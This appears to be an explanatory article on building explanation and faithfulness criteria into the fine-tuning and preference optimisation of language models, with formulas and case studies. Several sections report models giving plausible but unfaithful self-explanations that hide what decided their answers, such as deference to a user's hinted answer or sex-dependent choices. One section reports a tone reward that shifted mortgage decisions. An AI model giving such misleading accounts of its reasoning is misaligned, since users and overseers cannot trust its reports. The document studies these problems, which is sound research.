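# Explanation and interpretability criteria in the fine-tuning and preference optimisation of language models

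## What training optimises and what counts as an explanation

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller, more selective data, so that it follows instructions and gives answers people want. Fine-tuning nearly always targets the answer. Explanations come afterwards, when someone asks the finished model why it answered as it did, or computes an explanation from its inputs and internal workings, and then examines the explanation.

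Some researchers instead make explanation part of the training objective, for example by rewarding a model for reasons that match its behaviour or by forcing its predictions through components that people can name. They do this because people often trust a model's answers and explanations when they have no practical way to check them, as Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. In that situation, an explanation that misstates what produced the answer is worse than no explanation. Whether training can produce reliable explanations, and what is lost in doing so, depends first on what the training methods optimise and what counts as an explanation.

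### The training objectives

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the tokens of the example output, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to that output, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

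Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the next token of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it ($y_{<t}$). This is the same loss as in the original next-token training, but as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict users' questions. Before SFT, a model that receives "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more questions about capitals. Afterwards it answers "Paris". However, SFT has no way to mark an output as bad. If the examples include explanations, the model learns to write similar ones, whether or not they are true.

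People often find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to write a good one, and preference optimisation exploits this. It makes outputs that someone judged better more likely than outputs judged worse. The classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. People compare pairs of its outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network $r(x, y)$ that gives an output a numerical score. For a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, the reward model's loss is

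$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens in the right direction. Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

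The left-hand term is the average score over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The right-hand term is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange outputs on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

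Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the best possible model under the KL-penalised objective has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. They turned this around and solved for the reward, which comes out as $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. A comparison of two outputs for one prompt involves only the difference between their rewards, so the awkward extra quantity cancels. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives

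$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(x, y_w) - u_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big], \qquad u_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $u_\theta(x, y)$ is the part of the reward that remains after the cancellation. It is positive when the model gives an output a higher probability than the reference model does. Training now needs only a fixed set of pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

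Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, goes back to reinforcement learning but simplifies it. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ outputs, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The training signal for output $i$ is its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

that is, how far the output scored above or below its siblings, in standard deviations. If two outputs out of four earn 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. If all four earn the same reward, none has an advantage and there is nothing to learn from the group. Training then maximises

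$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the outputs, so $\rho_i$ is how many times as likely the updated model is to write output $i$. Clipping this ratio to within a small number $\varepsilon$ of 1 removes the incentive to push it far from 1 in a single round. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 outputs per question for its mathematics training.

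Current models go through many rounds of such training. Lambert describes RLHF as one component among several, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Two properties of the formulas matter for explanations. First, none of them specifies what the reward or preference is about, so a score for good manners and a score for honest explanation enter at the same place. Second, SFT and DPO ordinarily learn from a dataset prepared in advance, while GRPO learns from the current model's own outputs.

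### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a user asks whether Rome or New York is further north and adds, "I'm fairly sure it's New York." The model answers "New York" and explains that New York has much colder and snowier winters, as expected at a higher latitude. Rome is slightly further north. Suppose the same model answers "Rome" when the user leaves out the remark.

The sentence about winters is a self-explanation, text in which a model says why it gave its answer. A chain of thought looks similar, but the model writes it before the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes the two by the order of generation. A model generates a self-explanation from the prompt and the answer, whereas it generates a chain of thought from the prompt alone and then uses both to generate the answer. Reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes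 first, and even then it may not. For example, a model may answer "New York" because of the user's remark and still write a chain of thought about snow.

An attribution is a list of scores $(s_1, \dots, s_n)$ that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One method is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. Other methods use gradients, or fit a simple model to the network's behaviour on many slightly altered copies of the input. LIME, a widely used method, fits a linear model in this way and uses its weights as the scores. In the example, a good attribution would give the words "I'm fairly sure it's New York" a high score.

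Explanations can also refer to the inside of the model. A concept bottleneck is a layer that the prediction must pass through, and each of its units stands for a named concept. One could therefore check whether a unit for "the user has stated an opinion" was active. For a model without such a layer, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) serves a similar purpose by rewriting the internal activations as a few active features, which people then try to name. The strictest kind of explanation is the sufficient reason, a part of the input that fixes the prediction whatever the rest of the input is. If the model would answer "New York" to any version of the question that contains the user's remark, the remark alone is a sufficient reason.

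The form of an explanation affects what a reader can learn from it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared attributions put into words with reasons that models wrote themselves, and the models' own reasons were much more useful for predicting their answers to altered questions.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The explanation about winters is tidy and would persuade many readers, but it leaves out what decided the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as potentially the worst case, and give the example of a judge who consults a model that predicts reoffending and believes the stated reasons are the real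 ones.

A faithful explanation need not describe good reasoning. If a model gives a wrong answer because the user seemed sure of it, "I went with New York because you seemed sure" is a faithful explanation. Hase and Potts (2026) explicitly accept this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A model trained with their method may defer to a user or a professor as much as before, and they ask only that the deference appear in its reasoning.

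Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model's process would already understand the process and would not need the explanation. A small experiment in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) supports this. Hase and Bansal showed explanations of two classifiers to 32 students with some training in computing or statistics, collected more than 2,100 predictions of what the classifiers would do, and asked the students to rate the explanations. The ratings did not predict which explanations helped students anticipate the classifiers' behaviour. A composite of several methods was among the best-rated but gave no clear improvement.

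Cases like the Rome example are common in practice. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 leading models of late 2025 multiple-choice questions with planted hints that pointed to wrong answers. When told simply to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7% of trials. When the hint was a user's belief, they chose the hinted wrong answer 45.5% of the time and acknowledged the belief 43.6% of the time. An explicit instruction to report hints raised the mention rate to 100%, but the models also appeared to report a hint in 68.2% of the questions that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. The 68.2% may be too high, because Mehta's software counted any response that contained words such as "hint" or "notice", which would include a response stating that there was no hint. The 45.5% may also overstate the influence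 of the hints, since a model that picks the hinted wrong answer might have picked it anyway.

### Testing explanations against behaviour

Asking again without the hint shows whether the model would have given the same answer. This is a counterfactual test, which changes one thing in the input and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Without the remark "I'm fairly sure it's New York", the answer becomes "Rome". The explanation fails because it did not mention the remark, which was decisive.

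Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, express the test using two yes-or-no quantities. Influence, $\mathcal{I}$, is 1 if the change to the input altered the answer. Mention, $\mathcal{M}$, is 1 if the explanation cites what changed. A faithful explanation has $\mathcal{M} = \mathcal{I}$, so an explanation fails if it omits an influence or claims one that did not exist. Several earlier tests used only cases where the answer changed, so a model that mentions everything would pass them. Cheah and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset, which gives a score of zero to a model that always mentions the change and to one that never does.

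However, the test covers only the factor that the experimenter thought to vary, and mentioning a factor is a crude proxy for explaining its influence. For example, "You suggested New York, but I checked and the winters confirm it" mentions the user's remark but is still misleading.

A broader standard is simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read the explanation can predict the model's answers to other inputs. Hase and Bansal distinguish forward simulation, in which the observer predicts the output for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, in which the observer sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. Someone who had read only about cold winters would predict "New York" with or without the user's remark, and would be wrong about the version without it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023)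 uses two criteria for explanations, generality (whether the reader can infer the model's answers to many other inputs) and precision (whether those inferences are correct).

Some answers are easy to guess with no explanation at all, so the useful quantity is the improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define the normalised simulatability gain as

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}},$$

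where the two accuracies are those of an observer with and without the explanation. If the explanation lifts accuracy from 70% to 80%, it has removed a third of the errors and the gain is 0.33. They used other language models as observers, and applied the measure to 18 models on yes-or-no questions about patients, employees, incomes and the like. Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%. Between roughly 5% and 15% of explanations, however, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved.

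Untrained explanations probably carry some real information for questions of this kind, but this does not hold everywhere. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar comparison on explanations of model behaviour "in the wild", with five observers of very different strength. It tested two models, one small and one very large, and found no benefit from their explanations before any special training. The choice of tasks may explain the disagreement. The observers are also a concern, because a language model can predict another model's answer without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines this problem.

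### Putting the criterion into the objective

With a test in hand, one can train on it. The general form is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is any of the losses above, applied to the answer. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ is large when the explanation violates the chosen criterion, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the two terms become two rewards that are added together. Both terms act on the same parameters, so the explanation term can also change the answers. This may make them less accurate, but it doesn't have to. For example, the model can get a reward for $\mathcal{M} = \mathcal{I}$ by learning to report that the user's remark influenced its answer, or by no longer being influenced by the remark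 and not mentioning it.

Many methods do not write out the sum, and they differ mainly in where the criterion enters:

- It can enter through the training data. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses attribution to find the input word that most influenced a prediction, writes a one-word explanation from it, and fine-tunes the model on the result.
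- It can enter through a reward or a preference label. Admoni and colleagues sample five explanations for each answer and compute which input words drove the answer and which drove each explanation. The explanation with the closest match and the one with the poorest become a preferred and a rejected output for DPO. No separate term protects the answers, and only the reference model in the DPO loss holds the rest of the behaviour in place.
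- It can enter through the architecture, as in a concept bottleneck, where the model cannot make a prediction except through the named units.
- It can enter as a signal from inside the model, for example from SAE features or from a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the internal activations.
- It can enter as a formal condition, such as the requirement that the words a model gives as its reason really do fix its prediction.

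All of these face a difficulty that training for correct answers does not, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model that gives it. Rome's latitude is the same for every model, so one fixed answer key works for all of them. But whether "because you seemed sure" is the right explanation depends on whether this particular model would have answered differently without the remark, and another model might have ignored it. Cheah and colleagues conclude that faithfulness "has no static ground truth", and they build a separate dataset for every combination of model and task. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that the most faithful form of explanation also varies between models. In sentiment classification, Llama 2 was most faithful when it rewrote the text to change the verdict, Mistral when it listed the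 important words, and Falcon 40B when it blanked them out.

Faithfulness also does not seem to be a by-product of accuracy. Admoni and colleagues compared the match between answer and explanation for right and wrong answers and found small differences in both directions. For the larger of their two models on commonsense questions, the rank correlation was 0.186 when the answer was correct and 0.182 when it was wrong.

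The lack of an answer key also complicates training, because the model keeps changing. A label recording that the user's remark swayed the model's answer may no longer be accurate after a few hundred updates. Cheah and colleagues address this by running the current model on both versions of each question at every training step. Using a dataset of explanations prepared in advance takes less computation, but its labels describe an earlier version of the model.

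## Adding written explanations to the training data

The simplest way to train on explanations is to put them in the text that the model learns to reproduce. The target then contains both an answer and a reason, and the SFT loss covers the tokens of both. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid crowdworkers to write a reason for every label in a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, and trained networks to produce labels and reasons together. By 2023, developers were taking explanations from stronger models instead. Microsoft's Orca, for example, learned from step-by-step explanations that GPT-4 wrote.

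A model can use an explanation to work out its answer only if the explanation comes before the answer. If a model that answers first still gives better answers than one trained without explanations, the explanations must have helped by changing its parameters during training.

### Real and scrambled explanations

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B to rate conversations from six datasets for naturalness, comprehensiveness and relevance. For each of the 18 pairings of dataset and quality, they trained one copy of the model on ratings alone and another on ratings with explanations. Each rating was the average of 12 scores from other language models, and one of those models merged the 12 accompanying explanations. The copy trained with explanations predicted the ratings better in all 18 cases, and explanations of 25 to 50 words gave most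 of the benefit.

They then replaced the explanations with meaningless strings of words and trained the model again to rate naturalness. The errors below are averages over seven test sets.

| Text added to the ratings | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 |
| The same, with common words drawn more often | 0.0160 |
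| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 0.0150 |
| The same, with common words drawn more often | 0.0159 |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 |

Training with words in random order, taken mostly from explanations of other conversations, still gave roughly a third to a half of the improvement. Shah and colleagues attribute this part to regularisation, meaning that the extra text keeps the model from fitting its training examples too closely. Their loss curves are consistent with this. Models trained on ratings alone often began to get worse on new conversations after one pass through the data, while models trained with explanations did not. The rest of the improvement required a real explanation of the right conversation. However, most of the test ratings also came from language models, so a lower error mainly means closer agreement with those models.

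Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, separated the effect of an explanation's words from the effect of its argument. They trained small models on multiple-choice questions, with explanations written by a larger model. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 63.1% on commonsense questions after training on answers alone, 67.2% with an explanation before each answer, and 70.9% with the explanation after it. When they shuffled the words within each explanation, the version that explained first fell to 34.6%, since it now had to write scrambled text before answering, but the version that answered first still scored 69.6%. The pattern was the same for two other small models and two other datasets.

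Training on 15 words selected from each explanation by attribution worked about as well as training on the whole explanation, whereas 15 words that merely resembled the answer gave almost no benefit. For a training question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, the selected words include "strength", "throw" and "faster". These words connect the question to its answer without making an argument, so a model can become more accurate from explanations without learning their reasoning.

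Explanations can also make answers worse. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained models from Alibaba's Qwen family on Chinese-language tasks such as topic classification and reading comprehension. The 7B model's average score was 88.5% with labels alone and 84.4% with an explanation after each label. They attribute the drop to the length of the explanations, because a long explanation outweighs a label of a few tokens when the loss is averaged over all tokens. When they averaged the losses for labels and explanations separately and added the two, the score rose to 88.8%, slightly above the result with labels alone. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained more, from 73.4% to 77.0%. The uniform gains in the conversation ratings may therefore not carry over to other tasks, at least unless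 the explanations are weighted carefully in the loss.

### Reasons for preferences

DPO data usually records which of two responses someone preferred, but not why. If the preferred responses also tend to be longer, the model may simply learn to write longer ones. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a written reason to each pair and trained the model to generate it.

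Write $e$ for the reason and $y_w \succ y_l$ for the fact that $y_w$ is preferred to $y_l$. By the chain rule of probability,

$$p(y_w \succ y_l,\, e \mid x) = p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\; p(e \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l).$$

DPO already models the first factor as $\sigma(u_\theta(x, y_w) - u_\theta(x, y_l))$. For the second factor, Just and colleagues show the model the prompt and both responses, ask why $y_w$ is better, and take the probability that the model gives to the written reason. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

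$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l, e)}\big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(x, y_w) - u_\theta(x, y_l)\big) + \gamma \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)\big].$$

The chain rule gives $\gamma = 1$, but making $\gamma$ adjustable lets developers choose how much the reasons count. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary DPO. The new term is an SFT loss on the reasons. The finished model writes a response without a reason, so the term can improve responses only through the parameters that the two tasks share.

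Just and colleagues had language models write the reasons for each preference and GPT-4o judge the responses. On a preference dataset derived from Orca, ordinary DPO needed 9,000 pairs to beat the SFT model about 60% of the time. With reasons added, 3,000 pairs were enough, and with more data the win rate passed 66%. The responses were also less than a fifth as long on average, which the researchers link to reasons that mentioned conciseness. Accuracy on trivia questions was slightly higher than with ordinary DPO (35.7% against 34.9%).

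Irrelevant text did not work in this case. A model trained on shuffled reasons, where each pair had a reason written for a different pair, won fewer than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons with the opposite meaning won 10%. The difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the results for scrambled words. A rating is one number, whereas a preference-trained model has to write whole responses, and training it to discuss the wrong text may damage its writing in general.

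The reasons also did not explain the trained model's behaviour. The language model that wrote them knew which response had won and produced a plausible justification, which may not have been the original judge's reason. Some later work addresses this. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) distils users' own justifications for their preferences into general principles. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain a reward model's scores, and uses counterfactual tests on the reward model to choose the preferred explanation in each DPO pair. *POVQA* (2025), which applies DPO to pairs of reasons and answers about videos, cautions that small preference sets can make training unstable or improve some metrics at the expense of others.

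### Explanations of known answers

On hard problems, every answer in a GRPO group may be wrong, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, get around this by giving the model the correct answer and asking for an explanation. For a question $q$ with correct answer $a^*$, the model writes

$$\tilde{c} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, a^*).$$

They then remove the answer from the prompt and treat the explanation followed by the answer, $(\tilde{c}, a^*)$, as a good output for the question alone. In the DPO version, this is the preferred output, and one of the model's ordinary attempts is the rejected one. The GRPO version adds the term $\eta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{c}, a^* \mid q)$ to the objective, with a small weight $\eta = 0.04$. This is again an SFT term, and it gives the model something to learn from even when all its own attempts fail.

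Zhou and colleagues argue that a good training example should be fairly probable under the current model, because very improbable text does little to improve the model's answers. This favours the model's own explanations over solutions by human experts, which are often terse and have low probability under the model.

The explanations should also be better than the model's ordinary reasoning. Let $X = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, c)$ be the probability that a piece of reasoning $c$ leads to the correct answer, and let $\mathbb{E}[X]$ be its average over the model's ordinary reasoning. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the correct answer multiplies the probability of each piece of reasoning by $X/\mathbb{E}[X]$. The average of $X$ then becomes $\mathbb{E}[X^2]/\mathbb{E}[X]$, which is never smaller than $\mathbb{E}[X]$. For example, if half of the model's reasoning has a 10% chance of leading to the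 correct answer and half has a 50% chance, the average rises from 30% to 43%. The argument assumes that a model with the answer in its prompt follows Bayes' rule exactly, which real models may not do. However, GPT-4o also judged that the explanations contained more correct steps than the ordinary reasoning.

The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. The middle column is for GRPO with an SFT term on expert solutions.

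| Model | GRPO | With expert solutions | ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.5% | 38.8% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.3% | 61.9% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 79.8% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.3% | 35.8% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.4% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 64.9% | 70.9% |

Most of the gain came from hard problems. At the highest of the five difficulty levels, the 3B Qwen model solved 2% of problems within four attempts after GRPO and 23% after ExPO. Before this training, it solved only 9% with 128 attempts, so ExPO probably did more than make the model's rare successes more frequent. The advantage over GRPO was smaller for the two largest models. In the DPO version, training on the model's own explanations gave better results than training on expert solutions in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was Llama on MATH when the explanations came from the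 current model at each stage of training (50.2%, against 53.6% with expert solutions).

An explanation of a correct answer can still contain mistakes. In one problem, a box holds three cards that are black on both sides, two that are red on both sides, and one that is black on one side and red on the other. Someone draws a card and sees a red side, and the model must find the probability that the other side is also red. The answer is 4/5, because four of the five red sides belong to the all-red cards. The model answered 1 on its ordinary attempt. When given the answer in its prompt, it found the right argument but also wrote that the box has six sides in total instead of 12. Zhou and colleagues expect the reinforcement learning part of the objective to keep the model from settling on such errors, and suggest lowering $\eta$ as training goes on.

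### Accuracy and faithfulness

The card explanation also doesn't mention that the model answered 4/5 because the prompt contained the answer. In a counterfactual test, removing the answer from the prompt changes the output. The trained model's reasoning could still be faithful. When the model works without being given the answer, it writes its reasoning first, and that reasoning may lead it to the answer. Higher accuracy can't establish this, because a model can also reach correct answers in a way its reasoning doesn't describe.

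In the e-SNLI experiments, a network trained to explain its answers often gave the correct label with an incorrect explanation. In one example from the dataset, the sentences "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" are labelled "contradiction", and the crowdworker's explanation is that someone holding a stick is not empty-handed. Adding such explanations to the training data barely changed label accuracy, which was 83.96% with them and 84.01% without. But when Camburu and colleagues checked the network's explanations for 80 correctly labelled pairs, only 35% were correct. Even the correct explanations had no influence on the label, because one part of the network chose the label before another part wrote the explanation.

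Camburu and colleagues also built a version in which one network writes a reason and a second network predicts the label from that reason alone. The best such system had a label accuracy of 81.7%, a loss of about two percentage points, and when its label was right, its reason was correct 64% of the time. The label in this design depends on the reason, but the dependence may lie partly in phrasing, because people tend to word their reasons differently for different labels. The second network could usually recover the label from a reason without being given either sentence. The design also doesn't show why the first network wrote the reason it did.

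Human ratings also don't show whether an explanation reflects what decided the model's answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that training on explanations made their 7B model more interpretable, because annotators rated its explanations about as highly as those of the commercial model that had written the training data. One of their criteria was "faithfulness", meaning that an explanation fits the input text and the label. An explanation can fit both and still omit what decided the answer. Training for faithfulness to the model requires a check against the model itself, such as the attribution scores Admoni and colleagues use to choose their training explanations, and rewarding explanations that read well would not provide that check.

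## Rewarding explanations for how they read

Reinforcement learning needs no example explanations, only a way to score the ones that the model writes. The cheapest scores depend on the text alone. Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 medical prompts with a reward that any word processor could compute. An answer with $n$ words, $v$ of them different, earns

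$$\min\left(\frac{n}{50},\, 1\right) + \frac{v}{n} + 0.3 \text{ for a sentence-ending mark} - 0.3 \text{ if } n < 5.$$

On 100 new prompts, the average answer grew from 34 to 63 tokens and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences. The answer about the early signs of a stroke, for example, changed from one long paragraph to a checklist. But the reward does not assess medical content, so a well-punctuated answer can score as highly with the wrong treatment as with the right one. Mishra and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy in the five prompts they examined closely, but they ran no medical benchmark.

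Other rewards come closer to what readers want. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Model Based Explainable Recommendation with Explainable Quality Reward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces two reward models to make explanations of product recommendations more personal and consistent. Another reward scores an explanation by its overlap with a reference text, but this only helps if the reference is true. *The Oracle and The Prism* (2025) gives an example of a reference explanation for a film recommendation in which *Back to the Future* was based on *The Wizard of Oz* and influenced by *The Phantom Menace*, which came out 14 years later. An explanation with similar errors scored high on overlap, while a correct one in different words scored low.

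### Mortgage decisions for two audiences

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) developed LEXMA, a training method for models that make a decision and explain it to different readers. They applied it to mortgage applications, where a loan officer wants to know the risks and an applicant wants plain language and some advice. The data are public US records from 2024, with 41 facts about each application, such as the loan amount and the applicant's income. They treated the lender's actual decision as the correct one.

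For an application $x$, the model (Qwen3 4B) writes a chain of thought $c$, then a short explanation $e$, then a decision $\hat{y}$:

$$c \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad e \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c), \qquad \hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, e).$$

Training has three stages. The first is SFT on 30,000 applications with explanations and decisions by GPT-5. Whenever GPT-5 disagreed with the lender, Cheng and colleagues asked it to find its mistake and try again. The second stage is GRPO on 15,000 applications, with a reward of 1 if the model's decision matches the lender's and 0 otherwise. The third is GRPO on 1,000 applications, with a reward for the tone of the explanation to the applicant:

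$$r(e) = \mathbf{1}[\text{FK}(e) \le 8] + \min(1,\, 4\,d(e)).$$

FK is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of US schooling a reader needs. The first term is 1 if the explanation is readable at grade 8 or below, and 0 otherwise. In the second term, $d(e)$ is the share of tokens in polite expressions such as "thank you" and "please". The term is highest when this share is a quarter.

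Training a model to be polite could also change its decisions. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues stored the results of the two GRPO stages in separate adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a frozen model. They froze the correctness adapter while training the tone adapter. The model uses only the correctness adapter when writing explanations for loan officers, and both adapters when writing for applicants.

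The table shows how often each system agreed with the lender. XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, combines many decision trees and does not produce written explanations.

| System | Prompt for loan officers | Prompt for applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| LEXMA after SFT | 75.7% | 71.7% |
| LEXMA after the correctness reward | 84.5% | 84.0% |
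| LEXMA after the tone reward | 85.1% | 82.5% |
| XGBoost | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Lenders approved about three quarters of the applications, so a system that approved everyone would score about 75%. By that standard, the two untrained language models did badly and SFT achieved little. Most of the improvement came from the correctness reward.

It also made the explanations to applicants harder to read and less polite, raising their average grade level from 6.9 to 9.4 and lowering the share of polite expressions from 22% to 17%. The tone reward lowered the grade level to 6.0 and brought the share of polite expressions back to 22%.

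Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tone reward didn't materially alter the decisions, partly because the F1 score for applicants stayed at 0.893. However, F1 combines precision and recall, which moved in opposite directions. Precision, the share of the model's approvals that the lender had also approved, fell from 89.8% to 83.0%. Recall, the share of the lender's approvals that the model also approved, rose from 88.9% to 96.7%. Together with the accuracy figures, these numbers imply that the model's approval rate for applications that lenders had denied rose from about 31% to about 61%.

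The tone reward made the model much more lenient towards applicants. This probably happened because the decision comes after the explanation, and a friendly explanation leads more naturally to an approval. Freezing the correctness adapter doesn't prevent this, because the tone adapter is still active when the model writes its decision. With the loan officers' prompt, the decisions hardly changed. An officer and an applicant could therefore receive different decisions about the same loan, which the two adapters should avoid.

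Three loan professionals compared explanations from the trained and untrained models for ten applications each, and preferred the trained model's in 24 of 30 cases. On a five-point scale, their rating for how well the explanation fitted the decision to the application rose from 2.2 to 3.9. Another 108 online participants, who imagined being the applicant, preferred the trained model's explanations in 418 of 536 comparisons. Their ratings rose from 3.4 to 4.1 for how easily they could act on the advice, from 3.7 to 4.1 for trustworthiness and from 3.7 to 4.4 for satisfaction.

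These ratings are weak evidence about the tone reward itself, because the trained model was compared with one that had gone through none of the three stages. Participants also rated the trained model as more polite (4.6 against 4.1), although both models used the same share of polite expressions. Some of the satisfaction may have come from the decisions, because the untrained model rejected more than a third of the applicants whom lenders had approved, while the trained model rejected about 3% of them.

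The ratings also do not show that the explanations are faithful. Cheng and colleagues argue that the explanation comes before the decision, so a reward for correct decisions also favours explanations that lead to them. But the chain of thought comes before both, and the model may already have reached its decision there. In one of their examples, a borrower with an income of $42,000 wants to refinance a $205,000 loan. The untrained model approves the application, while the trained model denies it and cites the income. Cheng and colleagues did not run a counterfactual test, such as raising the income, to check whether income determined the decision. This matters in lending because US lenders must give applicants specific reasons for a denial.

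### Separating the explanation from the task

A more thorough way to protect the task is to let a different model write the explanations. Tiwari and Chauhan (2026), in *Shielded RecRL*, did this for book recommendations. One model ranks the books for each user, and its parameters stay frozen. A small language model receives the chosen book and the user's reading history and writes an explanation, for which it earns

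$$0.5 \min\left(\frac{\text{words}}{40},\, 1\right) + 0.3 \,\frac{\text{relevant keywords used}}{\text{relevant keywords}} + 0.2 \text{ for complete, well-punctuated sentences}.$$

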